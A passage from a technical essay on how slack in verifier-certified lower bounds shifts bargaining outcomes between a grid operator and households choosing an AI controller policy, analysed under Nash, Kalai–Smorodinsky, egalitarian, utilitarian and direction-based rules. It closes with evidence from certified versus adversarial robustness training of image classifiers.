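The controller from the previous section protects vulnerable households with probability 0.95 under ordinary demand and 0.70 if everyone charges a car in the same hour. If nobody has any information about how likely such an hour is, the centre of the set gives each case a probability of 1/2, for a value of 0.825. The household body's score is therefore 0.825 − 0.125ε. If the existing arrangements would protect households with probability 0.80 in both cases, the body gains from the controller whenever ε is below 0.2. Bargaining over the certified lower bound L assigns ε = 1 to every party without asking them, so the controller scores 0.70 and looks worse than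 no agreement.

### Slack that expresses nobody's preference

This defence of L covers only uncertainty about the world model. The certified bound for the random walk in the previous section rose from 0.900 to 0.991 because the proof improved, not because any stakeholder became less cautious. A statistical bound likewise depends on a confidence level that someone other than the stakeholder may have chosen. For example, 100 trials without a failure give a lower bound of 0.9705 at 95% confidence and 0.955 at 99%.

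Until there is a better proof, a stakeholder doesn't know p and can coherently treat every value in [L, U] as possible. A stakeholder with ε = 1 would then act on L. But *Attitude toward imprecise information* treats the interval as information and the caution as a preference, and L merges them into one number. If L is low for one stakeholder and high for another, we can't tell from the two numbers whether the stakeholders differ or whether the verifier just proved a tighter bound for one requirement.

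A lower bound that is loose only because of the verifier's method does pass the linearity test. Suppose two policies each have L = 0.5 in an exact model, and their true probabilities could both be 0.5 given what has been proven. The worst case for a coin toss between them is then also 0.5, so hedging gains nothing. But linearity is not sufficient, because a utility must also rank policies as the stakeholder would if it knew what they do. If one policy has p = 0.95 and L = 0.80 and another has p = 0.90 and L = 0.88, a stakeholder that wants the requirement met prefers the first, although the second has the higher bound. This holds however much the stakeholder dislikes model uncertainty, because the model here is exact.

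The first premise remains only as a rule about the burden of proof. That rule suits a safety gate, but in bargaining, understating how well a policy serves the households does not protect them and may lead the parties to choose a policy that serves them worse.

### Separate bounds may describe no possible world

The second premise was that L is what the verifier has proven. With several requirements, L is a list of numbers, and each may come from a different model. Suppose policy Q meets requirements 1 and 2 with probabilities (0.9, 0.5) under model 1 and (0.5, 0.9) under model 2. Its certified scores are (0.5, 0.5), but neither model gives it both of those scores. With d = 0, the product of the certified gains is 0.25, while the product of the actual gains is 0.45 under either model.

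We now add policy R, which scores (0.6, 0.6) under both models. The table shows the results of applying the four rules from the first section with d = 0. By symmetry, the figures for models 1 and 2 are the same.

| Rule | Q, under either model | R, under either model | Q, from separate bounds | R, from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
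| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Utilitarian | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Three of the rules choose Q under each model but R when the parties enter the separate bounds. The example has no computational slack. A verifier that examined both models has enough information to show that Q has the larger product and the larger sum, but the parties lose that information when they keep only the lowest probability for each requirement.

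If the disagreement scores do not vary with the model, the egalitarian rule gives the same answer either way. It depends on the smallest number across parties and models, which is the same whether the search goes through parties or models first. Parties who plan to use separate worst cases therefore have a reason to prefer this rule, although they must accept that a percentage point of one requirement counts as much as a percentage point of another.

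### Whose caution

Two maxmin stakeholders would both prefer R, because the operator and the households each compare a worst case of 0.5 under Q with a certain 0.6 under R. Someone who first works out the total or the product under each model, and then takes the worst case, prefers Q. Whether choosing R is a mistake therefore depends on whether the worst case should be taken for each stakeholder separately or for the group.

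In *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007) prove that a weighted sum of individuals' worst-case values generally cannot be reconciled with society's own worst-case value. In their example, an act yields outcome x in one state and outcome y in the other. Person 1 wants only y, and person 2 wants only x. Each person gets nothing in one of the states, so both give the act a worst-case value of 0, and any weighted sum of these values is 0. But in each state one of them gets what they want, so with weights λ and 1 − λ, a society that also judges by the worst case must value the act at no less than the smaller weight. The two valuations agree only if one person has all the weight.

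Their theorem is more general. It assumes that society follows any unanimous strict preference, that people's tastes are diverse enough, and that the individuals and society all behave like expected-utility maximisers on some class of acts, such as those without uncertainty. Under these assumptions, either everyone whose preferences count is neutral towards uncertainty or one person is a dictator. This holds even if everybody has the same set of priors, so agreeing on the list of possible world models would not avoid the result. The theorem covers weighted sums but not the Nash product, though the table shows the same conflict for both.

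Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud also discuss what one would have to give up. One option is to add up cautious values computed separately for each individual, and accept that society will sometimes choose an act that is worse for it in every state. The utilitarian rule does this when it chooses R over Q, since under both models R has a total of 1.2 and Q has 1.4. The other option, which corresponds to the egalitarian rule, is to set society's value equal to the smallest individual value. This respects unanimity, though they say it is unclear which other axioms it satisfies.

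Another option is to weaken the unanimity requirement. In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos and colleagues say that a person unambiguously prefers one act to another if it has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution that person considers plausible, and they require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone holds it unambiguously. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* makes a similar distinction between the "objectively rational" choice of an act that is at least as good under every prior and the "subjectively rational" choice based on the minimum expected utility across priors.

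Neither stakeholder unambiguously prefers R, because the operator would do better with Q under model 1 and the households would do better with Q under model 2. They both reject Q, but each fears a different model, and Danan and colleagues call unanimity for opposite reasons "spurious". Their principle allows the group to choose Q. The example also bears on the first premise, because a higher L for R does not prove that R serves a stakeholder better. A ranking by L therefore goes beyond what the verifier has shown.

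Stakeholders may also disagree about which models are plausible. Danan and colleagues imagine a French government that puts the probability of severe warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, and a British one that puts it between 40% and 60%. Society can respect every unanimous unambiguous preference only if it uses probabilities that both governments accept, from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the governments would have no probability in common. When Danan and colleagues require society to respect these preferences only in choices where everyone has the same tastes over the outcomes, society may use any probability from 10% to 60%.

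With a range of models, society's ranking is incomplete, since one policy may be better under some models and worse under others. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes that an earlier criterion by Brunnermeier and colleagues is also incomplete, since it prefers a policy only if it is better under all plausible beliefs. To complete the ranking, Danan and colleagues give weight α to a policy's lowest value and 1 − α to its highest, where α measures the group's caution. Policy Q has a total of 1.4 under both models, so α does not affect its score. A policy with totals of 1.0 and 1.6 would beat Q if α were below 1/3. The group has to choose α itself, since no verifier can do so for it.

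Which approach is right depends on who decides. An authority that chooses on behalf of the parties has good reason to evaluate the compromise under each model and take a single worst case. Bargaining, however, requires consent. If the operator and the households would each refuse Q in favour of a certain 0.6, a rule that selects Q imposes a risk that neither accepts. The separate worst cases are then the right payoffs, even though they lead to a choice with a lower total under every model. This argument doesn't apply if the low numbers come from the verifier's method, because they then don't show that either party would refuse Q.

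### The Nash product as a joint probability

One could also avoid the problem of combining separate bounds by verifying a single number for each policy. That number might be the probability that both bargainers accept a proposal. In Bastianello and LiCalzi's reinterpretation of the Nash product, a mediator makes one proposal, which she can't impose. Each of two bargainers accepts it if it meets a private target, and the mediator assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ to their accepting. If the targets are independent, both accept with probability p₁ × p₂, so a mediator who wants an agreement maximises the product. A bargainer would refuse a proposal that offered only the default outcome, so the default has an acceptance probability of 0.

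Other rules correspond to other assumptions about dependence. Whatever the dependence, the chance that both accept is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂ and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). Bastianello and LiCalzi show that a mediator who assumes the largest possible chance follows the egalitarian rule and that one who assumes the smallest follows a form of the utilitarian rule. A wrong assumption about dependence can change the proposal. In one of their examples, two people divide a cake, and the mediator is sure that the first has the more ambitious target. The best proposal gives the first person 2/3 of the cake, but a mediator who wrongly treats the targets as independent proposes giving that person about 0.71 of it.

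We can replace "bargainer 1 accepts" with "requirement 1 holds". This is only an analogy, since a requirement can hold without anyone agreeing to anything. But when d = 0 and the requirements are independent, the Nash product is the probability that they all hold. For the grid, the product is 0.874 for policy B and 0.864 for policy A.

The requirements on a grid are unlikely to be independent, since a storm can upset the frequency and cut off households at the same time. If we don't assume independence, B's probability of meeting both requirements could be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.92. For policy C, the rule-based controller that is worse than B on each requirement, the range is 0.78 to 0.88. So C might meet both requirements more often than B if C's failures nearly always coincide and B's never do.

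A verifier could settle this by treating "requirements 1 and 2 both hold" as one requirement and certifying a lower bound on its probability. This bound does not assume independence, and it avoids combining worst cases that cannot occur together. For policy Q, the separate bounds of 0.5 and 0.5 guarantee only that the joint probability is at least 0, so their product, 0.25, is not a valid lower bound. But under each model the joint probability is at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, so a verifier that checks the conjunction directly can certify at least 0.4. Because the joint probability cannot exceed either separate one, a joint bound of 0.85 on the grid would prove that both parties do better than their fallback of 0.80.

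The parties would lose a good deal in exchange. A joint probability takes no account of their fallbacks. In the first section, the Nash solution moved from B to A once the operator's fallback exceeded 0.84, but the probability that both requirements hold is the same whatever happens if the talks fail. (One could drop policies that leave somebody below their fallback, but a strong fallback would still earn nothing more than that.)

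The joint probability also does not depend on whose requirement fails. Suppose one policy always keeps the frequency within its limits and protects the households with probability 0.85. Another fails each requirement with probability 0.075, never both at once. Both policies have a joint probability of 0.85. With d = 0.80, the gains are 0.20 and 0.05 under the first policy and 0.125 each under the second, so the Nash products are 0.0100 and 0.0156. The Nash solution is therefore the second policy, even though the two have the same joint probability. The joint probability also counts a run that fails one requirement the same as a run that fails both, so the households get no credit for keeping their supply when the frequency leaves its limits.

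Unequal bargaining power is hard to include as well. Bastianello and LiCalzi show that no form of dependence reproduces the weighted Nash product if one party has more than about 72% of the total bargaining power, as when it has three times the other's. They also find that their approach can yield the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only in special cases, because the probability that both parties accept a proposal does not depend on which other proposals are available.

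A certified conjunction therefore suits parties who mainly want all requirements met at once, but it is a poor choice for parties who are dividing something between them. It gives each policy a single bound, so one requirement can no longer have a looser bound than another, though the bound may still be looser for some policies than for others.

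## How slack moves the bargain

Parties who have only separate bounds may decide to bargain over them despite these objections. One might expect the result to favour the requirement that is easier to verify, because a tight bound gives a policy nearly full credit and a loose one gives it much less. This is correct for some kinds of slack, but several common kinds have the opposite effect. (The derivations below and the arithmetic on the grid do not come from a published source.)

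### Slack that depends only on the requirement

A simpler example replaces the three grid controllers, for now, with one controller that has a dial. At setting x, between 0 and 1, the controller keeps the frequency within its limits with probability p₁ = 1 − 0.2x and protects the vulnerable households with probability p₂ = 0.8 + 0.2x. The two probabilities always add up to 1.8, so every setting is efficient. With d = (0.80, 0.80) as before, the Nash product is largest at x = 0.5, where both probabilities are 0.90.

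Suppose the verifier finds p₁ exactly but gives only a lower bound L₂ = f(p₂) for the household requirement, where f is strictly increasing. This is requirement-level slack. A policy with a higher p₂ always has a higher L₂, so using the bounds instead of the true probabilities doesn't change which policies are efficient, though it can change which efficient policy the parties choose.

To find the direction of the change, consider a small turn of the dial that raises p₂ by δ. It raises the households' true gain by the proportion δ/(p₂ − d₂). At the true Nash solution it must lower the operator's gain by the same proportion, since otherwise turning the dial one way or the other would increase the product. But the same turn raises the households' certified gain by the proportion f′(p₂)δ/(f(p₂) − d₂), where f′ is the slope of f. The product of certified gains therefore increases if

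R = f′(p₂)(p₂ − d₂) / (f(p₂) − d₂)

is greater than 1. In that case the Nash solution shifts towards requirement 2. If R is below 1 it shifts away, and if R equals 1 it stays where it is. (This assumes that the households' certified gain is positive at the true solution and that the certified product has a single peak, as it does on this frontier if f is concave or a straight line. With other shapes, R gives only the direction in which the product first increases.)

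R is the percentage by which the certified gain grows when the true gain grows by one per cent. R is above 1 exactly when the slack grows by a smaller percentage than the true gain.

The simplest case is a constant slack of 0.05, so that L₂ = p₂ − 0.05. At the true Nash solution the households' gain is 0.10, but only 0.05 of it is certified. Moving one percentage point from the operator to the households lowers the operator's gain by 10% and raises the households' certified gain by 20%, so R = 2. The looser bound therefore helps the households by moving the Nash solution to (0.875, 0.925), where both certified gains are 0.075.

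A larger constant slack helps the households more, up to a point. With slack s, the Nash solution is (0.9 − s/2, 0.9 + s/2), so at s = 0.19 the households get 0.995 and the operator gets 0.805, barely more than its fallback. At s = 0.20, even a true probability of 1 for the households has a certified bound of only 0.80, so no setting gives both parties a certified gain. If they insist on one, they keep the existing arrangements, and the households' true probability falls to 0.80.

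Now suppose the verifier certifies half of the households' gain, so that L₂ = 0.8 + (p₂ − 0.8)/2. The bound at p₂ = 0.90 is again 0.85, with the same slack of 0.05, but this time the Nash solution does not move, because the slack is proportional to the gain and so R = 1 everywhere. Halving the gain only changes its units, which does not affect the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. It does affect the egalitarian rule, which moves to (0.867, 0.933), where the operator's gain equals half of the households' gain. The utilitarian rule also moves, to (1.0, 0.8), because each point the operator gives up adds only half a point to the households' certified score.

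Slack can also shrink as p₂ rises. Suppose a proof adds up each household's probability of losing supply, and so counts an outage once for every household it hits. If this overstates the probability of failure by 50%, L₂ = 1 − 1.5(1 − p₂). The bound is again 0.85 at p₂ = 0.90, but R is now 3, and the Nash solution moves to (0.867, 0.933).

The households lose if the verifier cannot certify requirement 2 above some ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.88, L₂ equals p₂ up to that value and stays at 0.88 above it. Turning the dial past x = 0.4 lowers the operator's score without raising the households' certified score, so the Nash rule stops at (0.92, 0.88). f is no longer strictly increasing, and truly efficient settings beyond the ceiling look inefficient.

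| Bound on requirement 2 | L₂ at p₂ = 0.90 | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.90 | (0.900, 0.900) | (0.900, 0.900) | (0.900, 0.900) | all settings tie |
| Constant slack of 0.05 | 0.85 | (0.875, 0.925) | (0.875, 0.925) | (0.875, 0.925) | all settings tie |
| Half the gain | 0.85 | (0.900, 0.900) | (0.900, 0.900) | (0.867, 0.933) | (1.000, 0.800) |
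| Failure overstated by half | 0.85 | (0.867, 0.933) | (0.867, 0.933) | (0.880, 0.920) | (0.800, 1.000) |
| Ceiling of 0.88 | 0.88 | (0.920, 0.880) | (0.943, 0.857) | (0.920, 0.880) | settings with p₂ up to 0.88 tie |

All entries are true probabilities. (With the ceiling, several settings tie under the egalitarian rule, and the table gives the one that is efficient on the certified scores.)

The middle three rows have the same slack at the true Nash solution, but their Nash choices differ. So to predict how a bound that is 0.05 too low affects the bargain, one also has to know how the slack changes from one policy to the next.

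The rules also respond to different features of the bound. Under the egalitarian rule, any slack at the old solution makes the households look like the worse-off party, so they get more if possible. Under the utilitarian rule, only the slope matters, and it favours the households if it is above 1 and the operator if it is below 1. Under the Nash rule, the effect depends on how the slope compares with the fraction of the gain that is certified. Parties would therefore need to check separately for each rule whether slack had harmed them.

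The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses each party's largest possible gain, so its column in the table depends on which agreements are considered when finding that gain. The table follows Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, and considers only agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement payoff. If one considers every setting of the dial instead, the operator's largest gain stays at 0.20 under constant slack and the solution is (0.886, 0.914), which still favours the households but by less.

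### The same effect in the literature on risk aversion

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a party's utility function changes because the party becomes more risk-averse. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European imports while it joins. If both sides' payoffs are linear in the tariff t, which runs from 0 to 1, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the country becomes more risk-averse, so that its payoff is √t, the tariff falls to 1/3, which is worse for the country. Doubling the Union's payoff in the linear case leaves the tariff at 1/2.

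The responsiveness condition implies a shift in the same direction. When t rises by one per cent, √t rises by only half a per cent, so R = 1/2. A bound that starts at d and flattens as p rises has the same effect as √t. The stakeholder whose requirement the bound covers gets less, as a more risk-averse bargainer would. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in 1981.

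Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove a condition almost identical to R > 1. They compare two bargainers who face the same opponent. Replacing one with the other gives the opponent less exactly when the new bargainer's utility has a higher elasticity with respect to his share at the original Nash solution. This condition becomes R > 1 if the original utility is the true gain and the new one is the certified gain.

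They also argue that the familiar link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile. Under the Nash solution, a bargainer's toughness depends on attitudes to risks that include breakdown or very bad agreements. Attitudes to risks among good outcomes have no systematic effect. For any bargainer, they construct another who is more averse to every risk except those involving breakdown or comparably bad outcomes, yet is tougher against every opponent.

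Constant slack is a simple case of this. If we count any setting with L₂ below 0.80 as no agreement, the households' certified gain is 0 until p₂ reaches 0.85 and then rises one for one with p₂. Someone with this payoff would be risk-neutral above 0.85 but would gamble below it. They would gain nothing from a guaranteed p₂ of 0.84, but would expect to gain 0.015 from a coin toss between 0.80 and 0.88. The bound gives the households the same bargaining position as this person, even though they have no taste for gambling themselves.

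Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found another way the usual direction can reverse. When an agreement may leave a player worse off than disagreement, a more risk-averse player may need better terms to accept it. Similarly, on the grid, settings with p₂ between 0.80 and 0.85 truly improve on the households' fallback but have bounds below it, so a household body that goes by the bounds will hold out for more. However, the player in Roth and Rothblum faces a real risk, while the shortfall on the grid may come entirely from the proof.

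### The disagreement point has slack too, or none

In the constant-slack example, the households' certified gain is (p₂ − 0.05) − 0.80 = p₂ − 0.85, so the slack has the same effect as raising their fallback, or disagreement payoff, from 0.80 to 0.85. Bossert discusses the principle that a party whose disagreement payoff rises, while everything else stays the same, should not end up worse off. He credits William Thomson (1987) with showing that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions meet conditions of this kind.

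This equivalence holds because d had no slack. Having no slack there is plausible on a grid, where the existing arrangements have years of operating records and a new controller has only a proof. But if the parties verify the existing arrangements with the same method, and the resulting bound is also 0.05 too low, the disagreement score is 0.75, the slack cancels in the subtraction and the Nash solution returns to (0.90, 0.90).

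A stakeholder who wants proof of an improvement has a reason to reject this, because proving that p₂ exceeds the fallback probability requires a lower bound on p₂ and an upper bound on the fallback. Suppose the certified interval for the existing arrangements is [0.75, 0.85]. Subtracting 0.85 from the lower bound on p₂ gives the households a certified gain of p₂ − 0.90, and the Nash solution moves to (0.85, 0.95). With the same bound on the controller, the households' true probability is therefore 0.90, 0.925 or 0.95, depending on whether the parties use the lower bound, the true value or the upper bound for d.

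Slack can also move the bargain in the opposite direction. Old arrangements may be harder to verify than a new controller because they can include undocumented equipment and informal habits of the control-room staff. If the old arrangements' lower bound is 0.70 and the controller's slack is still 0.05, the households' certified gain is p₂ − 0.75, which is larger than their true gain, and the Nash solution moves to (0.925, 0.875). Using a lower bound for d makes every agreement look better than it is, so it is not a conservative choice.

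When the same function f applies to both the policies and the fallback, a straight-line f has no effect on the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because both are scale invariant. For instance, if a proof overstates every failure probability by half, the existing arrangements score 0.70, the households' certified gain is 1.5 times their true gain, and R = 1. Only the curvature of f can still move these two solutions. By the 1981 theorem, the stakeholder is hurt if the bound flattens out as p rises and helped if it steepens. The factor of 1.5 can still affect the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions.

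### A rule that ignores the size of the scores

For two parties, no acceptable rule that uses only the certified scores and d makes a choice independent of f, though parties who don't know f might look for such a rule.

To see why, suppose both requirements now have slack and compare two possible verifiers. A halving verifier certifies half of each true gain. A curved verifier certifies g₁ − 2.5g₁² of the operator's gain g₁ and 2.5g₂² of the households' gain g₂. On the dial, these are all valid lower bounds that increase with the true gain. Both verifiers produce pairs of bounds that form the same line, L₁ + L₂ = 1.7, so a rule that uses only these pairs and d must pick the same pair for both verifiers.

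Suppose the rule picks the bounds (0.85, 0.85). These correspond to different settings under the two verifiers, with true probabilities of (0.90, 0.90) under the halving verifier and (0.859, 0.941) under the curved one. The only settings with the same bounds under both verifiers are the two ends of the dial, where one party gets its maximum and the other gets nothing beyond its fallback. A rule that is immune to both kinds of slack and always finds an efficient agreement must therefore choose one of those ends.

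Lloyd Shapley proved the general result in 1969. As Kıbrıs (2004) states it in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, only dictatorial rules for two agents are independent of which utility functions represent the agents' preferences. Safra and Samet (2004) illustrate this with rescalings that slide every point along the frontier but leave the frontier unchanged, so a solution would have to be a point that does not move. With three agents, there are efficient and symmetric rules that don't depend on the choice of utility functions.

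Such independence may also be undesirable. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) gives an example where neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is independent of order-preserving rescalings, but points out that those rescalings also remove information about the players' attitudes to risk. With satisfaction probabilities, the loss would be considerable. An increase from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the chance of failure, but a rule that uses only the order of the scores cannot distinguish it from an increase of one percentage point.

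Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, get around the impossibility by using information about the policies themselves. They describe a policy by a list of numerical settings x. A mediator needs two things from each party i: its favourite settings x*ᵢ, and the direction in which a small change of the current settings would raise its score fastest. Their Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) starts from some x and repeats the step

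new x = x + α × Σᵢ (distance from x to x*ᵢ) × (unit vector in party i's preferred direction),

where α is a step size that shrinks over time. The process stops where the pulls cancel. Without the distances, two parties pulling in opposite directions with equal strength would keep the settings wherever they happened to start. With them, a party that is further from its favourite pulls harder.

On the grid's dial, the operator prefers x = 0 and the households prefer x = 1. The operator pulls with strength x and the households with strength 1 − x, so they balance at x = 0.5, where the true probabilities are (0.90, 0.90). This balance point does not depend on f as long as f′(p₂) is positive, because replacing p₂ by f(p₂) multiplies the gradient of the households' score by f′(p₂), which changes neither the gradient's direction nor the households' preferred setting.

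Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with two parties whose costs are x² and (x − 1)² for x between 0 and 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both x = 1/2. If the first party's cost becomes x⁴, which ranks the options the same way, these solutions move to about 0.60 and 0.62 respectively, by direct calculation, while DiBS stays at 1/2. The same paper shows that no method based only on directions can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for every standard problem, so DiBS is a different compromise, not a way to recover the true Nash solution from distorted scores.

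DiBS therefore resists any smooth requirement-level slack whose bound has a positive slope. This includes constant slack, even of 0.20 or more, because the procedure does not use d. It does not resist a ceiling, because a ceiling can create ties. With a ceiling of 0.88, every setting from x = 0.4 upwards has the same household bound, so the result depends on which one the mediator records as the households' favourite. If it is x = 0.4, the pulls balance at x = 0.2, where the true probabilities are (0.96, 0.84). If it is x = 1, the process settles at x = 0.4, where they are (0.92, 0.88).

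It also fails when slack makes the bound fall while the true probability rises. Suppose controllers with a setting above 0.6 are hard to analyse, so L₂ peaks at 0.6 although p₂ keeps rising. Then 0.6 appears to be the households' favourite, the balance is at x = 0.3, and they end up with 0.86.

Because DiBS ignores d, it can leave a party worse off than its fallback. If the households' fallback were 0.92, DiBS would still choose a setting that protects them with probability 0.90. Treutlein's objection to normalising utilities applies here too. The parties could exclude settings below anyone's fallback, but they would then need the levels of the scores, so the slack would matter again.

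The result also depends on how the designers number the settings, so the method replaces dependence on the scale of the scores with dependence on the scale of the settings. If the designers relabel the dial with y = √x, the two favourites are still 0 and 1 and the pulls balance at y = 0.5, but that is x = 0.25, which gives (0.95, 0.85). If the controller is a neural network, the settings would be its weights, and the distance between two sets of weights may have little to do with how well they serve anybody.

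The theoretical guarantees need strong assumptions. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the costs are strongly convex and smooth, the procedure always converges to Pareto-stationary settings, where, to a first approximation, no small change improves every party's score at once. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends part of this result to the irregular functions typical of neural networks, but it shows only that some subsequence of the steps converges to a Pareto-stationary point, not that the whole sequence does.

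Murthy and colleagues also applied a one-step version of the direction-based method to a simulated robot arm that learns ten tasks at once, treating each task as a bargaining party. With the original rewards, this method completed 89% of tasks on average, and a method based on the Nash solution completed 97%. They then replaced the reward for a single task with a distorted version, such as its fourth power with the sign kept. In three such tests, the direction-based method completed 85%, 92% and 70% of tasks, while the best of the other methods completed 70%, 83% and 57%. Training with the Nash-based method became too unstable to produce reportable results.

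These figures support using directions when one suspects a severe distortion and cannot correct it, although performance is somewhat worse when there is no distortion. The fall to 70% also shows that the method was not fully robust in practice. Murthy and colleagues explain that a monotone change to a reward can become a non-monotone change to the function that the learning algorithm minimises. They chose their distortions arbitrarily, so we cannot tell from the experiment how the method would perform with the milder slack of a typical verifier.

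### Slack that differs between policies

So far, we have assumed that two policies with the same true probability have the same bound. We now drop that assumption and go back to the three separate controllers. Suppose the verifier returns the following lower bounds.

| Policy | True probabilities | Certified lower bounds | Slack | Product of certified gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.90) | (0.95, 0.82) | (0.01, 0.08) | 0.0030 |
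| B | (0.92, 0.95) | (0.91, 0.81) | (0.01, 0.14) | 0.0011 |
| C | (0.90, 0.88) | (0.89, 0.87) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.0063 |

The frequency bounds are tight for all three. The household bounds are loose for A and B but tight for C, whose simple rules make it easy to analyse.

The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules now all select C. Under the egalitarian rule, C wins because the smaller of the two parties' certified gains is 0.07 for C, 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it wins because it gives each party at least 60% of its largest certified gain, compared with 29% for A and 14% for B. On the true scores, however, both A and B are better than C for the operator and for the households. All four rules choose B on the true scores, but its certified scores are lower than A's on both requirements.

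This could not happen with strictly increasing requirement-level slack, which moves the choice along the frontier and so helps one party and hurts the other. Here, choosing C instead of B hurts both parties, raising the operator's probability of a failure from 0.08 to 0.10 and the households' from 0.05 to 0.12. C still improves on the existing arrangements for both parties, as its bounds guarantee, but the households gain only 0.08, compared with the 0.15 they would have gained from B.

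Only the utilitarian rule avoids C. It chooses A, which has a certified total of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for C and 0.12 for B. This margin is too small to count as an advantage of the rule. If the household bound for A were 0.80 instead of 0.82, the rule would choose C.

The mistake comes from the difference in household slack between C (0.01) and the other policies (0.08 or 0.14), not from the size of the slack. If the household bound were 0.14 too low for every policy, only B would have a certified gain for both parties, and all four rules would choose it once the parties had excluded policies below anyone's fallback. With the frequency bounds unchanged, the Nash rule selects C only if the household slack exceeds about 0.058 for A and about 0.093 for B.

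Comparing only three policies, without lotteries, does not cause the problem either. The rules still have a theoretical basis in this setting, since *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys axiomatic justifications for the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions on sets that are not convex. Allowing lotteries would not fix the outcome. If the bound for a lottery is the weighted average of the policies' bounds, the Nash and egalitarian rules still select C with certainty. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery that picks C with probability 0.64 and A otherwise, but A alone would give both parties a higher true satisfaction probability than this lottery.

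Knowing f for each requirement would not help, because no order-preserving function maps the true household probabilities to these bounds. The true order is B, A, C, and the certified order is C, A, B. DiBS cannot help either, because it needs settings that vary continuously. Even with a continuous family of controllers, the bounds might lead it towards the ones that are easiest to analyse.

### When the easily verified requirement comes out ahead

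Whether bargaining over bounds favours easily verified requirements therefore depends on how the slack changes with the gain. Under the Nash rule, with requirement-level slack and an accurately known d, it does if the slack grows more than in proportion to the gain. The sources of slack described earlier differ in how they grow with the gain.

Limited trials usually favour the requirement with the looser bound. With 100 trials and the exact 95% method, 20 failures give a lower bound of 0.723, 10 give 0.836, 5 give 0.898 and none gives 0.9705. If the share of successes matches the true probability, the slack is about 0.08 at p = 0.80 and 0.03 at p = 1. If the households' score comes from such trials while the operator's is exact, the Nash choice on the dial moves to a p₂ of about 0.94. The bounds also rise more steeply near 1, so the households would still gain if the existing arrangements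 had also been tested in 100 trials.

An allowance for errors in the world model can work in the same direction. If the parties multiply the household bound by 0.95, which is roughly (1 − ε)^n for n = 500 steps and ε = 0.0001, the slack is 0.045 at p₂ = 0.90 and 0.050 at p₂ = 1. The slack grows much more slowly than the gain, which doubles between those two points. The Nash solution moves to about (0.879, 0.921), which favours the requirement with the longer horizon. Applying the same factor to d would remove this effect.

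The claim is most likely to be right for proof methods that perform poorly at high probabilities. With a fixed grid and a time limit, these methods can produce a ceiling, such as the 0.80 that the baseline of Badings and colleagues reached on the inverted pendulum. If the ceiling is between d and the true Nash score, the choice moves away from the households. If it is at or below d, no certified agreement is left, and the operator loses too, even though its requirement is easy to verify.

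Under the egalitarian rule, the claim is nearly always false when the slack is requirement-level and d is accurate, because the rule compensates for a low certified score until the bound reaches a ceiling. Under the utilitarian rule, the claim is true when each additional point of true probability raises the bound by less than a point.

When slack differs between policies, a claim about requirements no longer describes its effect. In the example with A, B and C, three of the rules favoured the easily verified policy, which gave the households a worse result even though their bound for it was tight. Badings and colleagues found longer-trained pendulum policies harder to certify, which suggests that this is a practical concern. If better controllers tend to be harder to analyse, the parties may agree on a worse one, with neither gaining from the slack.

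## Evidence from choices made on conservative scores

Whether parties who bargain over bounds really end up with worse policies is an empirical question, and there appears to be no published experiment in which anyone did so. But researchers and regulators in several fields choose by conservative scores, and some of them have measured or argued over the results. Nearly all this evidence concerns a single decision maker. It can show how slack distorts a choice, but says less about how slack divides the gains between stakeholders. (The calculations for controllers and power plants below are hypothetical, and their arithmetic does not come from a published source.)

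### Networks trained for their certificates

The closest parallel is the training of image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers therefore often require the network to classify an image correctly under every change that alters no pixel by more than ε. The share of test images that meet this requirement corresponds to p. A verifier can prove that some of the images meet it, and their share, called the network's certified robustness, corresponds to L. Researchers also attack the network by searching for allowed changes that cause a misclassification. The share of images that survive the attack is an upper bound on p, because the attack may have missed such a change.

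The two main ways to train for this requirement are adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, and certified training, which runs the verifier inside the training loop and adjusts the network to improve the bound. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that adversarial training often gives good results against attacks, but certified robustness usually remains low with every verifier of the type they study. They add that a large gap between attacked and certified robustness remains even after years of work on certified training. Ranking networks by L therefore favours those trained for the verifier, which may not be the ones that best resist attacks.

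For each image, certified training uses the lowest score the verifier allows for the correct class and the highest score it allows for every other class, even if no single altered image could produce all these scores. A network can improve on this measure by becoming more robust or by becoming easier to analyse.

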